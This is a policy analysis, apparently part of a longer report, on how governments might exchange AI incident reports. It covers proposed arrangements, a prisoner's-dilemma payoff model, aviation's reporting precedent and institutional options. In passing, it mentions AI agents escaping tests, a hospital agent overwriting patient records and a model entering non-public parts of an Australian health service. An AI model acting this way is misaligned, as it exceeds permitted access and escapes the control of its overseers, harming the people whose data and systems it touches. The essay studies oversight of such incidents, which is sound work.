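Financial regulators have chosen an approach closer to the OECD's. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from the world's largest economies, published its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) in April 2025. It covers cyber incidents and other operational failures, such as a payment system outage. The format defines each piece of information in a report, such as the time of discovery and the effect on customers, and lets a bank update the same report as it learns more. A machine-readable version lets computers check and combine the reports.

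Under FIRE, national authorities still decide which incidents a bank must report, how quickly, and what the public sees. They can adopt all or only part of the format. A count of FIRE reports would therefore have the same weakness as a count of OECD forms.

The format is still valuable to banks because many of them must already report the same incident to several authorities on different forms. AI developers are only starting to face that problem, as California, New York, Illinois and the EU introduce separate reporting duties. Most countries don't require AI incidents to be reported, so the OECD form can't save companies any work there. It is most immediately useful in places that already have reporting laws, where regulators could add fields for the country, dates and exposure to their own forms before those forms become hard to change.

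## Exchanging incident reports between governments

Two governments that record AI incidents on similar forms still have to decide whether to share the completed forms with each other. An exchange could help one country fix a fault before it causes harm there. It could also reveal how many incidents each government had missed. By late 2026, governments had proposed or agreed to several such arrangements, but their public statements did not indicate that they had yet exchanged any incident reports through them.

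### What governments have proposed

On September 21, 2026, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission called for shared reporting of serious safety incidents, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of Finland's president. Neither the United States nor China signed. On October 28, at an online meeting of the Commission and 22 countries, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested starting with a pilot, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Interested countries would agree on categories of incident and on what to record, then work out how to exchange the information securely. They would decide on a wider framework only after seeing what worked.

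Wong wants reports from the governments, businesses and other organisations that use AI, because most information about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers. He would include near misses that no current law covers. Suppose a hospital's AI agent overwrote patient records and staff restored them from a backup an hour later. The hospital might have no duty to report this, but other hospitals using the same agent would want to know.

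EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) describes a proposed exchange that countries could choose to join and that would respect security and commercial sensitivities. Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, announced expert talks among interested countries but gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

At a closed-door meeting in Singapore two weeks before Wong's speech, several countries also asked Anthropic and OpenAI directly for faster reports of AI cyberattacks, according to Ng (2026) in *Singapore International Cyber Week*. Singapore's coordinating minister for national security said that companies had generally shown "an attitude of cooperation" (CNA, *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing*, 2026), but this is much less than a promise to report by a deadline.

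On November 9, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They committed to sharing information and giving early warning, and recognised the value of classifying incidents in the same way. They went no further towards a new mechanism than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers did not.

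US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials on September 20, in talks that excluded export controls on chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). By September 26, both governments had announced an agreement to set up a "bilateral communication channel". The White House said it was for "SI incidents", while China's State Council said "AI incidents" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). SI, or super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI, so the two phrases may mean the same thing, but neither government has published a definition.

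Bessent said the channel would let either government quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models. As of November 17, nobody had said publicly who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

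An early enough alert could prevent that mistake, but a government cannot warn anyone about an incident that its own companies do not yet understand. OpenAI took about ten days to connect its agents with the Hugging Face breach. If the target had been a Chinese bank, the bank would have had those ten days to draw its own conclusions before the US government could explain.

The EU already has a legal basis for exchanging reports. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but lets the Commission and member states share it with regulators outside the EU where necessary, under arrangements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. The article has applied since August 2025, but it does not require any exchange. The EU may also have difficulty finding eligible partners with reports to share in return. Japan's AI law does not require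 incident reports, and it is unclear whether a state office like California's would qualify as another country's regulator.

The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD has run since February 2025, is the most public of these arrangements. AI developers voluntarily answer a questionnaire about their practices, including how they manage incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. The answers show whether a company has a procedure for handling incidents, but not how many incidents it has had.

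At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, OECD head Mathias Cormann called coordinated transparency and incident reporting the most important safety infrastructure to build now, according to dig.watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). dig.watch reports that he mentioned 25 organisations in this context. These were presumably the ones that had joined the framework by then.

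| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they share | Binding? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong's pilot | Interested countries | Serious failures and near misses, mostly from users of AI | No | Proposed in October 2026; no timetable |
| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | Information on serious cyber and control incidents | No | Signed in November 2026; no mechanism yet |
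| US–China channel | The two governments | Alerts about serious incidents with their own models | No published treaty or penalty | Agreed in September 2026; details unsettled in mid-November |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | EU authorities and approved foreign regulators | Confidential information, which can include incident reports | Confidentiality is binding; sharing is optional | In force; needs an arrangement with each partner |
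| Hiroshima framework | AI developers, through the OECD | Published answers about their practices | No | Operating since 2025 |

### Why countries and companies hold back

A useful incident report explains what went wrong, and that explanation may contain trade secrets. To describe how an agent escaped from a test, a developer might have to reveal how it trained the agent and which tools it gave it. If the agent used an unfixed security flaw, the report would also help attackers. Governments also worry that a frank account of a failure can show a rival what the country's best models can do.

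A company that reports an incident faces more legal risk if the regulator shares the report with another government. A regulator that promises leniency in return for candour cannot bind foreign prosecutors, and someone suing the company could try to get the report from whichever authority has the weakest secrecy rules.

Disclosing failures can also make a company look worse than competitors that stay silent. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that Ng names in the account of the closed-door meeting in Singapore, had both disclosed failures to contain their models. Governments had good reason to question them, but would have had no reason to call in a developer that had kept similar failures secret.

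Game theory can show why countries might withhold reports that they would all benefit from sharing. Suppose countries A and B each choose whether to publish full reports on their serious incidents. The following points are invented:

- Reading the other country's reports is worth 5 points, because it prevents accidents at home.
- Publishing costs 2 points, 1 for preparing the reports and 1 for the lawsuits they make easier.
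- If only one country publishes, it loses 3 points of business to the other, whose AI now looks safer.

Each cell gives A's points first and then B's.

| | B reports | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | 3, 3 | −5, 8 |
| A withholds | 8, −5 | 0, 0 |

Government A scores 5 points more by withholding its incident reports, whether or not government B reports. A gets 8 instead of 3 if B reports, and 0 instead of −5 if B withholds. B faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both withhold and get nothing, although each would have gained 3 points if both had reported.

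Several remedies change the payoffs. A safe harbour for candid reports removes the 1-point loss from lawsuits. Confidential exchange removes the 3-point loss of business because customers never see the reports. The governments could also agree to send reports only to countries that contribute their own.

| Arrangement | Each country's points if both report | A's and B's points if only A reports | A's gain from withholding if B reports | A's gain from withholding if B withholds |
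|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open reporting | 3 | −5, 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Open reporting with a safe harbour | 4 | −4, 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Confidential exchange | 3 | −2, 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Confidential exchange with a safe harbour | 4 | −1, 5 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, for contributors only | 4 | −1, 0 | −4 | 1 |
| The same, with published national totals | 4 | −2, 1 | −3 | 2 |

Confidentiality and a safe harbour make withholding reports less attractive, but a country still does better by withholding, because it can read the other's reports without contributing its own. Only the rule that members must contribute changes this. Under that rule, a country does best to report if it expects the other to report, and to withhold if it expects the other to withhold. The exchange therefore needs a few members who trust each other enough to start.

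The last row assumes that a country would lose 1 point of business to the other if it alone published its total. A country is still better off reporting if the other does, because it would learn nothing from the other's total alone and can get the details only by contributing.

Real countries can also cheat by withholding only some of their incidents. A government could share a few minor ones, keep its access to everyone else's reports and publish a misleadingly low total. The exchange could remove this temptation by publishing one combined total for all its members, but then outsiders could not compare the members with each other.

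Countries also face this choice every year, which can make cooperation worthwhile even with open reporting. Suppose each side reports until the other withholds, then never reports again. Withholding earns 8 points once, while continued reporting earns 3 points a year. Reporting is better if each year matters at least 62.5% as much as the year before. But this works only if each country can tell when the other withholds, and a country that hides its incidents looks the same as one that had none.

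### How aviation shares its failures

Wong took his idea from aviation, where a 1974 crash showed the danger of not sharing safety warnings. On December 1, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when they could descend. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

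The FAA, the US aviation regulator, set up a voluntary reporting system in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA, which can't penalise pilots, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

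The international rules are in annexes to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, which 193 countries have joined. The country where an accident happens must investigate it and notify the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft. Those countries can send representatives, who see the evidence and comment on the draft report. For larger aircraft, the investigators send a preliminary report within 30 days. They should publish the final report within 12 months if possible. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and any proceedings to assign blame must be separate. Countries must also run both mandatory and voluntary systems for reporting incidents.

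Compliance is patchy, as the figures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) showed, with many final reports missing. Limited capacity is one reason, and politics can be another. Three years after the 2022 crash of China Eastern Flight 5735, which killed 132 people, China had published no final report. The exchange between governments worked better than publication did. American investigators took part because the aircraft was a Boeing, and they helped to read its flight recorders in Washington.

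Several features of aviation seem to have made sharing incident reports easier. Airlines around the world fly the same types of aircraft, so a fault found in one country is immediately relevant in others. Crashes are almost impossible to hide, so there is less to gain by not reporting them. Airlines also know that one company's crash can frighten passengers away from the others.

### How far the analogy holds for AI

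Air accident investigators usually have wreckage and flight recorders, and they can often trace the cause to a broken part or a particular decision. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is its activity log. The log may record what the agent did but not why, and the developer may be unable to reproduce the failure. A shared report could therefore describe an AI failure accurately and still give other countries little idea how to prevent it.

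Investigators of AI incidents also have less time, because a frontier developer may replace the model before they can finish a 12-month inquiry. Aviation's 30-day preliminary report is therefore a better precedent, even though its conclusions are less certain.

The small number of frontier developers makes anonymity difficult. NASA's aviation reporting system can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others. If an exchange of five AI developers published an anonymous report of an escaped agent, and three of them had denied having one, readers would suspect only the other two. But a handful of companies can negotiate common rules more easily than hundreds can.

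Aviation also has few makers of large airliners, and much of its information comes from the many airlines and crews that fly them. Wong's proposal to collect reports from AI users resembles this more closely than laws that rely on developers do. A bank and a hospital in different countries could report the same fault in one model without waiting for the developer to admit it. But users would miss failures inside the developer's laboratory, including most of those that worried governments in 2026.

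Rivalry between governments may be the greatest difference between sharing incident reports in aviation and in AI. An airliner accident report reveals little of military value, and the Chicago Convention does not cover military aircraft. The same frontier model can write software for a shop and attack a foreign network, so governments cannot separate civilian reports from secrets as easily. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, suggests that the United States and China start by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder even that, according to EconoTimes.

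### One body, a club or linked national systems

The September call asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI reaches certain capability thresholds. A global body could give every country one definition and one place to send reports. It would include countries that use foreign AI and have no domestic developers to question. Rivals can belong to the same organisation, as the United States, China and Russia do in ICAO.

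A global body would need the United States and China as members, since most frontier developers are based there. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the two countries holding their first AI dialogue while President Trump publicly rejected guardrails. Even if both joined, a treaty could take years, and aviation's record suggests that many countries would report late or not at all.

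A club of willing countries could start much sooner. Wong favours small groups from different regions, each working on a specific task. Such a group could share its reports only with countries that contribute, the rule that made cooperation worthwhile in the invented example. It could also learn a lot without the developers' home countries. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. Australia signed the September call, and if it joined the pilot, it could warn the other members of such an incident even if the US government did not.

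The main objection to a club of governments that exchange incident reports is that the countries with the most to reveal may not join. Members would then publish incidents while non-members published none, and a careless reader would conclude that AI was safest outside the club. The Paris Declaration partly avoids this problem by including American companies, even though the US government did not sign. Those companies could report directly, but companies that declined to sign would have no duty to report.

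The third approach translates reports from one national form to another, so no country would have to change its law first and companies could keep filing the same reports. The EU could use its confidentiality provision to exchange translated reports with one partner at a time. Translation seems the most realistic way to connect regulators that already receive reports.

Converting a report from one country's format to another's cannot supply information that nobody collected. If the original form doesn't ask for the date of discovery, that field will be blank in the converted report. Conversion also cannot produce reports of near misses from a country that requires reports only of deaths. These gaps matter less for warnings than for comparing safety performance, because a regulator can act on a single incomplete report.

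These approaches could work together. A club could test common categories, national regulators could translate their reports into those categories, and a later treaty could adopt the ones that worked. The US–China channel could handle emergencies in the meantime, since the two countries can exchange urgent alerts without agreeing about minor incidents.

### What a confidential exchange could tell outsiders

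A confidential exchange would let the participating governments see one another's incidents, but it would not by itself help the public, such as researchers or foreign buyers, compare countries. A government could also quote the secret figures selectively to support its own industry. However, the signatories of the Paris Declaration agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations of frontier models in a standard format. That should help outsiders compare test results, but not the harm that models cause in everyday use.

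An exchange could publish a comparison of how completely two regulators record incidents without releasing any reports. Some incidents affect several countries at once, for example when a model used in countries A and B gives the same dangerous advice in both. Suppose the exchange finds that A's regulator recorded 40 incidents that affected both countries and met both reporting thresholds, while B's recorded 25. Both regulators were drawing on the same set of incidents, so the share A's regulator recorded was 1.6 times the share B's recorded, even if nobody knows how many incidents both missed.

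An outsider could use that ratio to adjust the countries' published rates. If A reported 2 incidents per million uses and B reported 1, A's adjusted rate would be 1.25 times B's (2 ÷ 1.6) instead of twice B's. This assumes that each regulator is as good at recording purely domestic incidents as those that cross borders. That may not be true, because a large developer's failure in several countries attracts far more attention than a local company's mistake. The exchange would also need enough shared incidents that the ratio wasn't mostly due to chance, and a way to check that neither government had withheld any.
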